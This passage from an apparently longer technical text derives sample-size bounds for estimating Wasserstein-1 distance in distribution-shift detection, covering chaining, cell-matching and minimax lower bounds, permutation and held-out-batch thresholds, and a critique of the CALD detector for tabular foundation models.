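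Despite its better exponent, the chain can need more points than the single list. In three dimensions, with the leading term of the Kolmogorov–Tikhomirov entropy, the chain needs roughly 4 million points to bring the expected W1 error below 0.2, while the single list needs 278,000 for a guarantee with 95% confidence. In ten dimensions, the chain needs 2.4 × 10¹⁵ points with the constants derived above. With von Luxburg and Bousquet's constants, it needs 3.5 × 10¹⁹, because their integral extends to a scale half as large and the leftover term is doubled. The chain derived here needs fewer points than the single list at ε = t/4 only when t is below about 0.05 in three dimensions and 0.08 in ten.

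### From the average error to a guarantee

Chaining bounds the expected error, and McDiarmid's inequality extends this to a bound that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a quantity depends on n independent points and changes by at most cᵢ when only the i-th point changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds its expectation by at most √(½ Σ cᵢ² · log(1/δ)). In Sutherland's proof, we reveal the points one at a time. Revealing the i-th point changes the expected final value by an amount that lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ, so we can bound the sum of these changes as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms.

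Moving one of n sample points changes the sample average of a 1-Lipschitz function by at most D/n. The distance W1(P, Pₙ) therefore also changes by at most D/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ

W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ E W1(P, Pₙ) + D · √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

The added term doesn't depend on the dimension. For D = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, it is 0.012. So in high dimensions, W1(P, Pₙ) is large but nearly constant from one sample to the next.

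### Moving mass between cells

We can also bound the expected error by constructing a transport plan between P and Pₙ. *Statistical optimal transport* proves the same rates this way before giving the chaining argument. A slightly more careful version of the proof gives much smaller sample sizes than either covering argument.

We divide the unit cube into 2^(dj) cells of side 2^(−j), for each j from 1 to J. We begin with the smallest cells and match as much of the mass of P as possible with mass of Pₙ in the same cell. In the maximum norm, this mass moves at most 2^(−J). A cell that has more of one distribution than of the other keeps the excess, and we try to match it within the cells of twice the side, and so on up to the whole cube. Mass that remains unmatched in cells of side 2^(−j) may have to travel up to 2^(−j) farther than we had allowed. The unmatched mass at that level is half the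 sum of |P(Q) − Pₙ(Q)| over the cells Q, so

W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ 2^(−J) + ½ Σⱼ 2^(−j) Σ_Q |P(Q) − Pₙ(Q)|.

The theorem in *Statistical optimal transport* has a coefficient of 2 in place of ½, because it counts the unmatched mass of both distributions and charges for the whole distance at each level. (It also has a factor √d for Euclidean distance.)

The fraction of sample points in a cell of probability p has a standard deviation of at most √(p/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of |P(Q) − Pₙ(Q)| over 2^(dj) cells is at most √(2^(dj)/n). Hence

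E W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ 2^(−J) + (1/(2√n)) Σⱼ 2^(j(d/2−1)), with j running from 1 to J.

The terms depend on the scale 2^(−j) in the same way as the contributions to the entropy integral, so the rates are the same, and the constants are explicit and small. The next table adds the McDiarmid term, uses the best J for each dimension, and shows how many points ensure W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ 0.2 with probability at least 0.95.

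| Dimension d | One list at ε = t/4 | Matching mass in cells | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 145 | 9 |
| 2 | 14,300 | 487 | 5 |
| 3 | 278,000 | 2,130 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 57,300 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 3 |

In ten dimensions the requirement falls by a factor of about 400,000, partly because the smallest cells have side 1/8, while the list at ε = 0.05 uses cells of side 1/20. That difference accounts for a factor of (20/8)¹⁰, or about 9,500. The remaining requirement of 850 million points is still more than most test batches contain.

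These sample sizes apply to every distribution on the cube, but only for the maximum norm. For other settings, *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022) gives explicit constants in ℝ^d. It notes that some of the earlier proofs lead to rather large constants, as the entropy integral did above.

In two dimensions, the correct rate is of order √(log n / n), as Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády discovered, and both chaining and the cell argument give slower rates. The proof in *Statistical optimal transport* follows Bobkov and Ledoux. It blurs the sample slightly with Gaussian noise, then compares P with Pₙ frequency by frequency. The squared error of each Fourier coefficient is at most 1/n on average. These squared errors, weighted by the inverse square of their frequencies, add up to order log n / n, and the square root of that sum is of order √(log n / n). The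 cell argument takes a square root at every scale before adding, so its bound has a factor of log n instead of √(log n).

### The published two-sample bound

Sriperumbudur and colleagues combine symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality into a bound for any IPM. Let ν be the largest absolute value that any function in F takes. Their Theorem 11 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|γ_F(Pₙ, Qₘ) − γ_F(P, Q)| ≤ √(18ν² log(4/δ)) · (1/√n + 1/√m) + 2Rₙ(F) + 2Rₘ(F),

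where Rₙ(F) is the Rademacher complexity on the reference sample and Rₘ(F) the complexity on the test batch.

The constant 18 comes from applying McDiarmid's inequality twice to each sample, with failure probability δ/4 each time. The first application bounds the largest error by its expectation plus √(2ν² log(4/δ)/n). The second bounds the expected Rademacher complexity by the complexity on the observed points plus the same term. Symmetrisation doubles the second term, so the total is 3√(2ν² log(4/δ)/n), which equals √(18ν² log(4/δ)/n).

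For the Lipschitz class, ν is finite only after we fix the free constant in each function. Requiring f(x₀) = 0 gives ν ≤ D, and centring each function's range on zero gives ν ≤ D/2. With ν = D = 1, δ = 0.05 and samples of equal size, the confidence term is 17.8/√n. Bringing this term alone down to 0.2 takes about 7,900 points in each sample, even in one dimension. Centring the functions reduces this to about 2,000.

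We can avoid most of the remaining sample requirement here. The second use of McDiarmid's inequality is worthwhile if we compute the Rademacher complexity from the data, but an entropy bound in the maximum norm over the domain holds for every possible sample. We can therefore apply the inequality just once, to the sum W1(P, Pₙ) + W1(Q, Qₘ). With probability at least 1 − δ, this sum exceeds its expectation by at most D · √(½(1/n + 1/m) log(1/δ)). For equal sample sizes the bound is 1.73/√n, which falls below 0.2 at 75 points per sample.

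Corollary 12 of the same paper follows from putting the Kolmogorov–Tikhomirov entropies into von Luxburg and Bousquet's integral. For a bounded domain in ℝ^d, the error of the plug-in estimate of W1 is of order rₙ + rₘ in probability, with constants that depend on the domain. The following rates hold for both W1 and the Dudley metric.

| Dimension d | rₙ, bounded convex domain with interior | rₙ, any bounded domain |
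|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) log n |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) log n | n^(−1/3) |
| above 2 | n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/(d+1)) |

(For kernel-based test functions, the corollary gives n^(−1/2) in every dimension.)

The slower rates in the last column come from the proof, not the shape of the domain. The entropy bound for a general domain contains a logarithm of 1/ε, which Sriperumbudur and colleagues replace with a term proportional to 1/ε, raising the exponent from d to d + 1. The convex rates hold for every bounded domain, because the domain fits inside a cube, which is convex, and every 1-Lipschitz function on the domain extends to the cube with the same constant. W1 is therefore the same whether we regard P and Q as distributions on the domain or on the cube.

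The same paper tests the estimate in simulations where the true W1 is known. One draws 250 points uniformly from each of two overlapping cubes and repeats this 20 times. The estimates improve as the samples grow, but at a fixed sample size they have a large bias in high dimensions.

### Dividing the error between two samples

A detector's error is at most W1(P, Pₙ) + W1(Q, Qₘ). To keep the total at or below t with probability 1 − δ, we can allow each sample an error of t/2 and a failure probability of δ/2. Halving the error increases the required sample size far more than halving the failure probability, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. For a total error of 0.2, each sample's error must be at most 0.1, which raises the single-list bound in three dimensions from 278,000 points to 8.9 million. Halving δ adds only 139 points. If P is known, the batch can use the whole error allowance,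 and 278,000 points are enough.

When reference data is plentiful, we can divide the error unequally, allowing 0.05 for the reference sample and 0.15 for the batch. The single-list bound then requires about 284 million reference points and 1.2 million batch points, so the batch is about a seventh as large as under an equal division. However large the reference sample is, the bound still requires at least 278,000 batch points.

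When the sizes are fixed, the smaller sample determines most of the error. *Statistical optimal transport* gives the rate for d ≥ 3 as min(m, n)^(−1/d), up to a constant. With a million reference points and a batch of 500 in the three-dimensional cube, the cell argument bounds the expected error by 0.025 for the reference sample and 0.265 for the batch, or 0.290 in total. Adding a million reference points would lower the total bound to 0.285, while adding 500 batch points would lower it to 0.249.

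## How the sample size grows with dimension, diameter and Lipschitz constant

Chaining and the matching of mass in cells both bound the error W1(P, Pₙ) by a term of order n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions. No proof can improve this exponent. To see why, let P be uniform on the unit cube, and again take the test function f(x) to be the distance from x to the nearest sample point, here in the maximum norm. The average of f over the sample is 0, so W1(P, Pₙ) is at least the average of f under P.

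The points within r of one sample point fill at most a cube of side 2r, so the points within r of any sample point fill a volume of at most n(2r)^d. For r = ½(2n)^(−1/d), this is half the unit cube. On the rest of the cube f is larger than r, and therefore

W1(P, Pₙ) ≥ r/2 = ¼(2n)^(−1/d).

An error of 0.01 in ten dimensions therefore requires at least 25¹⁰/2, or about 4.8 × 10¹³, points. The argument doesn't use probability, so this bound holds for every sample, even if we choose the positions and weights of the points ourselves.

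Using every radius instead of only one gives a better constant. The fraction of the cube farther than r from all sample points is at least 1 − n(2r)^d, and integrating this over r gives

W1(P, Pₙ) ≥ (d/(2(d + 1))) · n^(−1/d).

A regular grid of n points attains this lower bound exactly, because the bound equals the average distance from a point of the cube to the centre of its grid cell. In ten dimensions, the number of points required for an error of 0.01 rises to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. The next table compares the lower bound with the upper bound from matching mass in cells, for an error of 0.1.

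| Dimension d | Necessary for any sample | Sufficient with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 17,800 |
| 5 | 1,256 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 3.8 million | 8.7 × 10¹¹ |

The columns are far apart, but they grow alike. Going from an error of 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the necessary numbers by 8, 32 and 1,024, and the sufficient numbers by 8.4, 31 and 1,020. (In one or two dimensions, the nearest-point bound falls faster than the actual error, which comes mostly from coarse fluctuations in the sample.)

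The same test function gives a lower bound on a detector's average estimate when nothing has shifted. Suppose the reference sample and a batch of 500 points both come from the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube. The distance to the nearest batch point averages 0 on the batch and, in expectation, at least 0.24 on the reference sample. The plug-in estimate is therefore at least 0.24 on average, although the true distance between the distributions is 0, and more reference data cannot lower this bound.

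Published constants can understate the effect. *Statistical optimal transport* uses the same function with Euclidean distance, but counts only the points deep inside cells that contain no sample point, and obtains a lower bound of n^(−1/d)/(108d). In ten dimensions this is below 0.001 even for a single sample point, so it doesn't rule out an error of 0.01 at any sample size. The bounds above also hold for Euclidean distance, because it is never shorter than the distance used there. Replacing the small cubes with Euclidean balls gives a bound of 0.83 · n^(−1/10), so an error of 0.01 takes at least 1.5 × 10¹⁹ points.

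### Estimators other than the sample

An estimator that always returns the uniform distribution has zero error when P is uniform, even without data. A lower bound that holds for every estimator therefore has to consider many distributions. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve over a class of distributions.

*Statistical optimal transport* bounds the estimation error from below by dividing the cube into 2n cells, putting mass 1/(2n) at each centre, and grouping the cells into n pairs. Within each pair, a fraction α of one cell's mass moves to the other, and the estimator has to infer the direction. With n samples, each pair receives one point on average, which is too few to infer the direction reliably. Each wrong guess misplaces a mass of α/n by at least (2n)^(−1/d). With α = 1/4, any estimator has an expected error of at least (1/16)(2n)^(−1/d)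 for some distribution on the cube.

For an error of 0.01 in ten dimensions, this requires 45 million points. The proof's condition on α still holds at α = 0.479, but this value nearly doubles the constant and raises the requirement to 30 billion points. In high dimensions, even doubling a constant greatly increases the number of points required.

Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, prove a version for general metric spaces. Let R(k) be the largest distance by which k points of the space can all be separated. For W1, the minimax error is at least

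c · R(k) · √((k − 1)/n), for every k up to 32n, with c ≈ 0.00025.

Taking k = 2 gives a term of order D/√n, where D is the diameter. On the unit cube, taking k = n gives n^(−1/d), so no estimator of P has a better worst-case rate than the empirical distribution. Because c is small, the theorem is informative only about rates. In ten dimensions, for example, it does not rule out an error of 0.01, however small or large n is.

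### Estimating only the distance

A detector needs only the distance W1(P, Q), but estimating this instead of the whole distribution reduces the error by at most a logarithmic factor. Liang (2019), in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric*, proved that every estimator of the distance has a worst-case error of at least order (log log n/log n) · n^(−1/d). Independently, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, proved the stronger bound (n log n)^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. With a million samples in ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, Liang's bound is 81% below the plug-in rate of n^(−1/d), and Niles-Weed and Rigollet's is 23% below it.

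The logarithm in the stronger bound comes from a discrete problem. Niles-Weed and Rigollet spread M points through the cube, about M^(−1/d) apart, and randomly assign M values to them. If a distribution over the values is far from uniform in total variation, much of its mass must move at least as far as a neighbouring point, so its W1 distance from uniform is of order M^(−1/d). If it is near uniform in total variation, its W1 distance is much smaller, because the random assignment keeps excess mass close to deficits. Distinguishing the two cases requires on the order of M/log M draws. With n draws, we can therefore take M of order n log n, which makes the spacing of order (n log n)^(−1/d).

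This leaves a gap of at most a factor of about log n in the sample size, which is about 14 at a million points. The gap was still open in November 2026. *Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation* (Kato and Wang, 2026) gives the same two rates for W1, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

Kato and Wang also ask whether the distance between P and Q is easier to estimate when they are known to be at least δ apart. For W2, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root, a fixed separation improves the rate in more than four dimensions from n^(−1/d) to n^(−2/d), but it does not improve the rate for W1. To prove the W1 result, they add a small isolated mass to each distribution, placed so that transporting it contributes exactly δ to the total distance. The total is then δ plus a multiple of the original unknown distance, which is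 as hard to estimate as before.

These limits apply to estimating the value of the distance. Testing only whether P and Q differ is a different problem, for which *Statistical optimal transport* gives a detectable separation of order n^(−2/d). *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that most logarithmic gaps in earlier work on this testing problem came from the proofs.

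The error can shrink faster than n^(−1/d) when the densities are smooth. If P and Q have densities with β derivatives (in the Hölder sense, so β can be fractional), Liang's minimax rate is n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), up to the same logarithmic factor. In ten dimensions with β = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many points instead of 1,024. *Fast Wasserstein rates for estimating probability distributions of probabilistic graphical models* (2025) has the same exponent for β = 1, with a local dimension in place of d. It also shows that requiring the density to stay above ½ doesn't improve the exponent, because averaging every hard case with the uniform distribution ensures such a density and only halves the distances.

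The plug-in estimate does not benefit from smoothness, because the nearest-point bound applies in full even to the uniform density, which is as smooth as possible. To benefit, a detector has to estimate smooth densities first and then compute the distance between them. *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance* (2019) shows that such estimators have a better exponent.

### Diameter and units

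As with the entropy, the diameter D matters only relative to the allowed error t. For a cube of side D, the nearest-point bound requires

n ≥ (dD/(2(d + 1)t))^d.

Many theorems assume a diameter of at most 1, so a user who rescales the data to apply them has to convert the error back to the original units. The set of 28 × 28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean diameter of √784 = 28, so an error of 0.1 after rescaling is an error of 2.8 before it. This equals the distance between an image and a copy in which every pixel has changed by 0.1.

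The diameter can also be much larger than the typical spread of the data, or infinite. Singh and Póczos instead assume that the average ℓ-th power of the distance from a fixed point is finite. For W1, with ℓ between 1 and 2, this adds a term of order n^(−(1−1/ℓ)) to the expected error. In ten dimensions, that term is smaller than n^(−1/10) when ℓ exceeds 10/9. Heavy tails therefore rarely change the exponent in high dimensions, though they affect the constants. The form of McDiarmid's inequality used so far no longer applies under this assumption.

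### What changing the Lipschitz constant does

The factor (L/t)^d in a sample-size formula can mean different things, depending on what else changes with L.

If we allow all L-Lipschitz test functions with no other restriction, the IPM and the sampling error both grow by a factor of L. In the example of 20 points on a line, L = 10 raises both the drift and the average noise from 0.1 to 1.0. The formula requires L^d times as many points only if we keep t fixed, which means asking for an error L times smaller relative to the shift.

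The effect is different if the test functions must also stay between −1 and 1. As L grows, this class approaches the one that defines total variation, so the true distance can never exceed 2. The noise keeps growing towards that limit. Take the function that is −1 at each sample point and rises with slope L until it reaches 1. For uniform P, it gives an error of at least

min(1, (L/4)(2n)^(−1/d)),

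so an error t below 1 requires at least ½(L/(4t))^d points. With a million points in ten dimensions, the error is at least 1 for every L above about 17.

In one dimension, the drift of 0.1 from the uniform distribution gives a true distance of 0.1 at L = 1. The distance reaches its maximum of 0.2 by L = 2.2, where a function can be −1 on the whole interval that the distribution leaves and 1 on the whole interval that it enters. At L = 100, two unshifted samples of 20 points have an average plug-in distance of at least 1.37, nearly seven times that maximum.

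For values in [0, 1], Avital and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times (L^d/n)^(1/(d+1)), where d is the doubling dimension. Reducing this bound to order t takes on the order of L^d/t^(d+1) points. The power of L matches the lower bound, and the extra factor of 1/t again comes from replacing a logarithm in the entropy with a power.

L can also be the Lipschitz constant of a feature map φ, such as a network that turns images into vectors, which the detector applies before comparing samples. If g is a 1-Lipschitz function of the features and φ is L-Lipschitz, then g(φ(x)) is an L-Lipschitz function of the input. The W1 distance between the feature distributions is therefore at most L · W1(P, Q). With L = 0.5, an input shift of 0.1 produces a feature shift of at most 0.05, so an estimate of the feature shift with an error of 0.05 is too coarse to measure it.

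If the features shift by t, the inputs must have shifted by at least t/L, but the inputs can also shift when the features don't. A constant map, for example, has L = 0 and removes every shift. To guarantee that a shift in the inputs also appears in the features, we need a lower bound |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≥ c · ρ(x, y) on the supports of P and Q, with c > 0. The feature shift is then at least c · W1(P, Q), because every plan for moving the features corresponds to a plan for moving the inputs. A map that discards most coordinates has no such c, except on data that barely vary in the discarded coordinates.

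A feature map φ saves samples when it reduces the dimension and preserves the shift. A small L doesn't by itself reduce the sample size, since multiplying φ by 0.5 halves both the feature shift and the sampling error. Projecting the ten-dimensional cube onto one coordinate is a 1-Lipschitz map, and in one dimension about 18,400 points are enough to keep the error within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This projection helps if the shift is visible in that coordinate.

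Singh and Póczos apply the same reasoning to the process that generates the data. Suppose a simulator renders images from three parameters, and the rendering map is L-Lipschitz. Covering the parameter space with balls of radius ε/L then gives a cover of the images by balls of radius ε. The expected W1 error is of order n^(−1/3) regardless of the number of pixels, and L affects only the constant. That constant can be large if a small movement of an object changes many pixels.

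### Intrinsic dimension

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show in general how the dimension of the data replaces the number of coordinates. They define the dimension of a distribution at scale ε as

log N_ε / log(1/ε),

where N_ε is the number of balls of diameter ε that cover the support, and the whole support has diameter at most 1. If N_ε grows like ε^(−s), this ratio tends to s. The cover may leave out a small fraction of the mass, which has to shrink as ε does. An outlying set of tiny probability therefore does not determine the dimension.

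As ε goes to zero, this leads to an upper and a lower dimension. The expected error is at most of order n^(−1/s) for every s above the upper dimension, when that dimension is greater than 2, and at least of order n^(−1/s) for every s below the lower dimension. The lower bound again comes from the nearest-point argument, because n small balls around the sample points cannot cover enough of the mass. For a distribution with a density on a smooth s-dimensional surface, both dimensions equal s, so s replaces d in the exponent.

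The dimension can also be infinite. Singh and Póczos consider data points that are themselves functions, a common model of images at unlimited resolution. If the data points are 1-Lipschitz functions on a square, and the distance between two functions is their largest difference, the covering number grows exponentially in ε^(−2) and the minimax error is of order 1/√(log n). Halving the error then requires raising n to the fourth power.

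Weed and Bach also give a finite-sample bound with explicit constants. For W1 it is C · n^(−1/s), where C = 27(2 + 1/(3^(s/2−1) − 1)) and s bounds the dimension at every scale the proof uses. For s = 3, C is about 91, so the bound requires 94 million points to guarantee an expected error of 0.2. For the three-dimensional cube, matching mass in cells requires 2,130 points to guarantee that error with 95% confidence.

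We can adapt the cell argument to keep its better constants. Let K_j be the number of cells of side 2^(−j) that the support of P meets. The proof applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to all 2^(dj) cells, but cells outside the support contribute nothing, so

E W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ 2^(−J) + (1/(2√n)) Σⱼ 2^(−j) √K_j.

The number of coordinates no longer appears in the bound. If the support is a curved three-dimensional surface that meets at most 10 · 2^(3j) cells at each level j, the bound gives about 16,000 points for an error of 0.2 at 95% confidence, even inside a cube with hundreds of dimensions. The bound for the full ten-dimensional cube was 850 million points.

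### Clusters and thin layers

Real data have different dimensions at different scales. Suppose the support of P lies in m balls of radius Δ, in a space of diameter 1. Seen from far away, P is just a list of m weights, and a sample estimates each weight with an error that falls like 1/√n. We can move the surplus mass between clusters and then rearrange the mass inside each one, which gives

E W1(P, Pₙ) ≤ 2Δ + ½√(m/n).

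With 10 clusters of radius 0.001, about 200 points ensure an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence, and 123,000 ensure an error of at most 0.01, in any number of dimensions. For m clusters of radius Δ, Weed and Bach bound the expected error with n points by 12√(m/n). Their bound holds for n up to m/(2Δ)², which is 2.5 million here, and guarantees an expected error of at most 0.2 with 36,000 points.

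The positions of points inside the clusters matter once the target error is well below 2Δ. If the 10 clusters are ten-dimensional cubes and P is uniform inside each, the nearest-point argument applied within the clusters shows that an error of 0.0001 requires at least 39 billion points. Extrapolating the square-root rate would give about 790 million.

Weed and Bach prove that convergence can slow in nearly any pattern as n grows, depending on the distribution. A fast rate at small n is therefore no evidence of the rate at larger n.

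The result for mixtures of m Gaussian clusters requires tight clusters, with σ, the square root of the total variance over all coordinates, at most e^(−6.25) ≈ 0.0019 on a scale where the diameter is 1. For the 28 × 28 images, this means pixel noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.0019, or about half a grey level in an 8-bit image.

Data can also lie near a low-dimensional surface S rather than exactly on it. If every point is within ε of S, moving each one to a nearest point of S shifts both P and Pₙ by at most ε, so the error is at most 2ε larger than for data on S. For ε = 0.001 and a flat three-dimensional S, the number of samples needed for an error of 0.2 rises only from 2,130 to 2,190. Weed and Bach obtain the rate n^(−1/3) for such data up to n = (3ε)^(−3), about 37 million points, but with C = 91 their bound is still 0.27 at that n and never reaches 0.2.

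### What a guarantee has to know

Using any of these bounds requires covering numbers at the scales that the proof uses, and an asymptotic dimension does not supply them. Weed and Bach's version that assumes dimension s only below some scale ε′ contains a term (27/ε′)^(s/2)/√n, which for s = 3 and ε′ = 0.1 exceeds 1 until n reaches about 20 million. A detector also needs covering numbers for Q, and nobody knows in advance what a shifted distribution will look like.

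One way round this is to count the cells that the sample occupies. The Rademacher complexity depends only on the observed points, so we can bound it without knowing the support. Let K̂_j be the number of cells of side 2^(−j) that contain at least one sample point. Applying the cell construction to random signs, with the test functions fixed at 0 in the centre of the cube, gives

2Rₙ(F) ≤ 2^(−J) + (1/√n) Σⱼ 2^(−j) √K̂_j.

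Symmetrisation and two uses of McDiarmid's inequality show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, W1(P, Pₙ) exceeds the right side by at most 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). We still need independent points and a known cube that contains the data, but we don't need to know the dimension. We can choose J after seeing the sample, because the inequality for Rₙ(F) holds for every J.

If the data vary in only three coordinates, 10,800 points are enough for an error of 0.2 with 95% confidence, compared with 2,130 when the support is known in advance. The same calculation works for the batch, using the batch's own cell counts. If a fault spreads the batch through many dimensions, almost every point has a cell to itself, and the bound on the batch's error becomes large. The user then knows that the estimated distance is unreliable, but only after collecting the batch. Guaranteeing in advance how many batch points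 are enough still requires an assumption about Q.

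## From an estimated distance to a detector: false alarms and detection power

A detector raises an alarm when the estimate W1(Pₙ, Qₘ) exceeds a threshold, which can be chosen using the error bounds. Suppose that, for any P and Q, W1(P, Pₙ) + W1(Q, Qₘ) ≤ η with probability at least 1 − δ. If nothing has shifted, the estimate is at most η with probability at least 1 − δ, so a threshold of η gives a false alarm with probability at most δ. If W1(P, Q) is more than 2η, the estimate exceeds η with probability at least 1 − δ, so the detector misses the shift with probability at most δ.

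The factor 2 is mostly avoidable. The estimate is a maximum over test functions, and the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. Hence E W1(Pₙ, Qₘ) ≥ W1(P, Q), so sampling noise can raise the average estimate but can't lower it below the true distance. By McDiarmid's inequality, the estimate falls more than

r = D · √(½(1/n + 1/m) log(1/δ))

below its own average with probability at most δ. The detector therefore catches every shift larger than η + r with probability at least 1 − δ.

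For a million reference points and a batch of 500 in the three-dimensional cube, the cell argument bounds the expected error by 0.290, and r is 0.055 at δ = 0.05, so the threshold is 0.345. The triangle inequality guarantees detection only for distances above 0.69, while the argument from averages guarantees it above 0.40. In ten dimensions with the same sample sizes, the threshold is 1.30, and the detector never raises an alarm because distributions on the unit cube are at most 1 apart in the maximum norm.

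Most of this threshold is a margin for distributions that may never occur in the detector's use. With 20 points per sample on a line, the threshold is 0.53 even if we use the exact average errors, but estimates for unshifted uniform samples exceed about 0.18 only 5% of the time. We can estimate a value like 0.18 from data, without covering numbers.

### Thresholds from permutations

A permutation test compares the observed estimate with the estimates that random relabelling produces. We pool the n reference points and the m batch points, choose m of the pooled points at random to act as the batch, and compute W1 between them and the rest. We repeat this B times. If b of the B relabelled estimates are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

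p = (b + 1)/(B + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α.

If P = Q, the pooled points are independent draws from one distribution, and every way of labelling m of them as the batch is equally likely. The real labelling is therefore distributed like the B random ones, and the B + 1 estimates are exchangeable (their joint distribution is the same in any order). The observed estimate is then equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is among the k largest is at most k/(B + 1). Ties can only reduce the chance of an alarm. With B = 99 and α = 0.05, the detector raises an alarm when the observed estimate is among the five largest of 100, and the false-alarm probability is at most 5% for every P, dimension and sample size.

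The added 1 counts the observed estimate as one of the B + 1 estimates. Without it, a test with 20 relabellings at α = 0.05 would raise an alarm even if one relabelled estimate were larger than the observed one, and the false-alarm probability would be 2/21, or 9.5%. With it, a 5% test needs at least 19 relabellings to raise any alarm. A 5% test that uses every possible labelling can never raise an alarm with only three reference points and three batch points. There are 20 labellings, but swapping the two groups leaves W1 unchanged, so even the most extreme labelling has a p-value of 2/20.

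Permutation thresholds work for any statistic. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025), for example, uses them with a distance built from one-dimensional projections. The drawback of permutation thresholds is computation, because each relabelling of the plug-in W1 requires solving another linear program.

The bootstrap is a similar method but doesn't have the same guarantee. It draws n points with replacement from the reference sample and m from the batch, and uses the spread of the resulting distances to approximate sampling error. *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) shows that this fails for Wasserstein distances even with unlimited data, although drawing fewer than n points fixes it. It fails because the distance has a kink where P = Q, as |x| has at 0. When there is no shift, the real sampling error arises at the kink, but the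 two samples are never exactly equal, so the resampled distances vary around a point beside it.

### Thresholds from held-out batches

If reference data are plentiful, the detector can instead set aside K batches of m known ID points each, separate from the reference sample. It computes W1 from the reference sample to each of these batches and to the deployment batch, and raises an alarm if the deployment value is among the k largest of the K + 1 values. With the reference sample fixed and no shift, these values are independent draws from one distribution, so the false-alarm probability is at most k/(K + 1). To keep the level at α, k must be at most α(K + 1). Even with k = 1, a 5% level again requires K ≥ 19.

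This method needs more data but less computation than a permutation test, and the same held-out batches can be reused for every later deployment batch. It also works when the points within a batch are dependent. If each batch consists of consecutive video frames, the frames aren't exchangeable, but batches recorded on separate drives can be. A permutation test breaks up the runs of similar frames, so it compares the batch with sets of points that are too varied. For example, the earlier batch of 100 readings on a line contains only 20 distinct values, each recorded five times. Against a very large uniform reference sample, a 5% permutation test would raise a false alarm on about half of such batches.

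The held-out batches must not overlap. If they are drawn repeatedly from one finite pool, they share points with each other but not with a new batch from P, so the K + 1 values are not exchangeable.

The 5% level is also an average over possible sets of held-out batches. If a detector with K = 50 held-out batches alarms whenever a new batch's value is among the three most extreme of the 51, its average false-alarm probability is 3/51, or 5.9%. Once the 50 held-out values are fixed, the false-alarm probability for future batches depends on those values, and it exceeds 10% for about 11% of possible sets. If K = 999 and the detector alarms on the 50 most extreme of 1,000 values, the false-alarm probability has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across sets. At 128 points per batch, the 999 batches require about 128,000 reference points.

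### A detector for tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) presents CALD, a detector that uses held-out batches with a statistic that isn't a distance. CALD monitors two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, and keeps a small labelled ID set, called the anchor set. When a batch arrives, CALD retrains the model's decoder, the last layers, which turn internal features into class predictions. It trains the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly and to contradict the model's original predictions on the batch. It then records the loss on the anchor set.

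The two aims conflict on an ID batch because it resembles the anchor set, so contradicting good predictions on the batch worsens predictions on the anchor set. They conflict less on a shifted batch, so the anchor loss ends lower. CALD repeats the procedure on K = 50 known ID batches of 128 rows and raises an alarm when the new batch's anchor loss falls in the lowest 5% of those 50 losses.

The false-alarm guarantee uses the rank argument with the direction reversed. If the support set, anchor set and training settings are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of the batch. If the batches are also independent and nothing has shifted, the 51 losses are exchangeable. Nguyen and colleagues bound the false-alarm probability by α + 1/(K + 1), which is 7.0% here. The bound doesn't depend on the number of columns in the table or the size of the network.

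Their appendix also derives a tighter bound of α on the false-alarm rate, but the derivation is off by one in the rank. The rule alarms when the new loss is below the ⌈α(K + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration loss. With a single calibration batch and α = 0.05, it alarms whenever the new loss is below the one calibration loss, which happens half the time. With K = 50, the rule compares the new loss with the third smallest calibration loss, so the false-alarm rate is 3/51, or about 5.9%. Comparing with the second smallest instead gives 3.9%, and using 59 batches with the third smallest gives exactly 5%.

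The main experiments don't meet the guarantee's conditions, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the learning rate for each dataset and model using data known to be shifted. In a separate experiment, a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection performance, with false-alarm rates close to the bound. Independent batches are also hard to obtain from small datasets. Fifty separate batches of 128 take 6,400 rows, but UCI Heart Disease, one of the 14 datasets, has fewer than 1,000 patients.

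On seven of the 14 datasets, the shift lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The better of the two versions of CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of these datasets and 71% on the seventh, UCI Heart Disease. These rates are experimental. The theorem about power applies only to very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it.

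CALD also raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches from a bank-marketing dataset. The shift in that dataset lowered the model's accuracy by 4.4 points, too little to count as harmful in this benchmark. The guarantee doesn't cover these alarms because it limits alarms only when P = Q, and here the distributions differ.

### Bias and fluctuation

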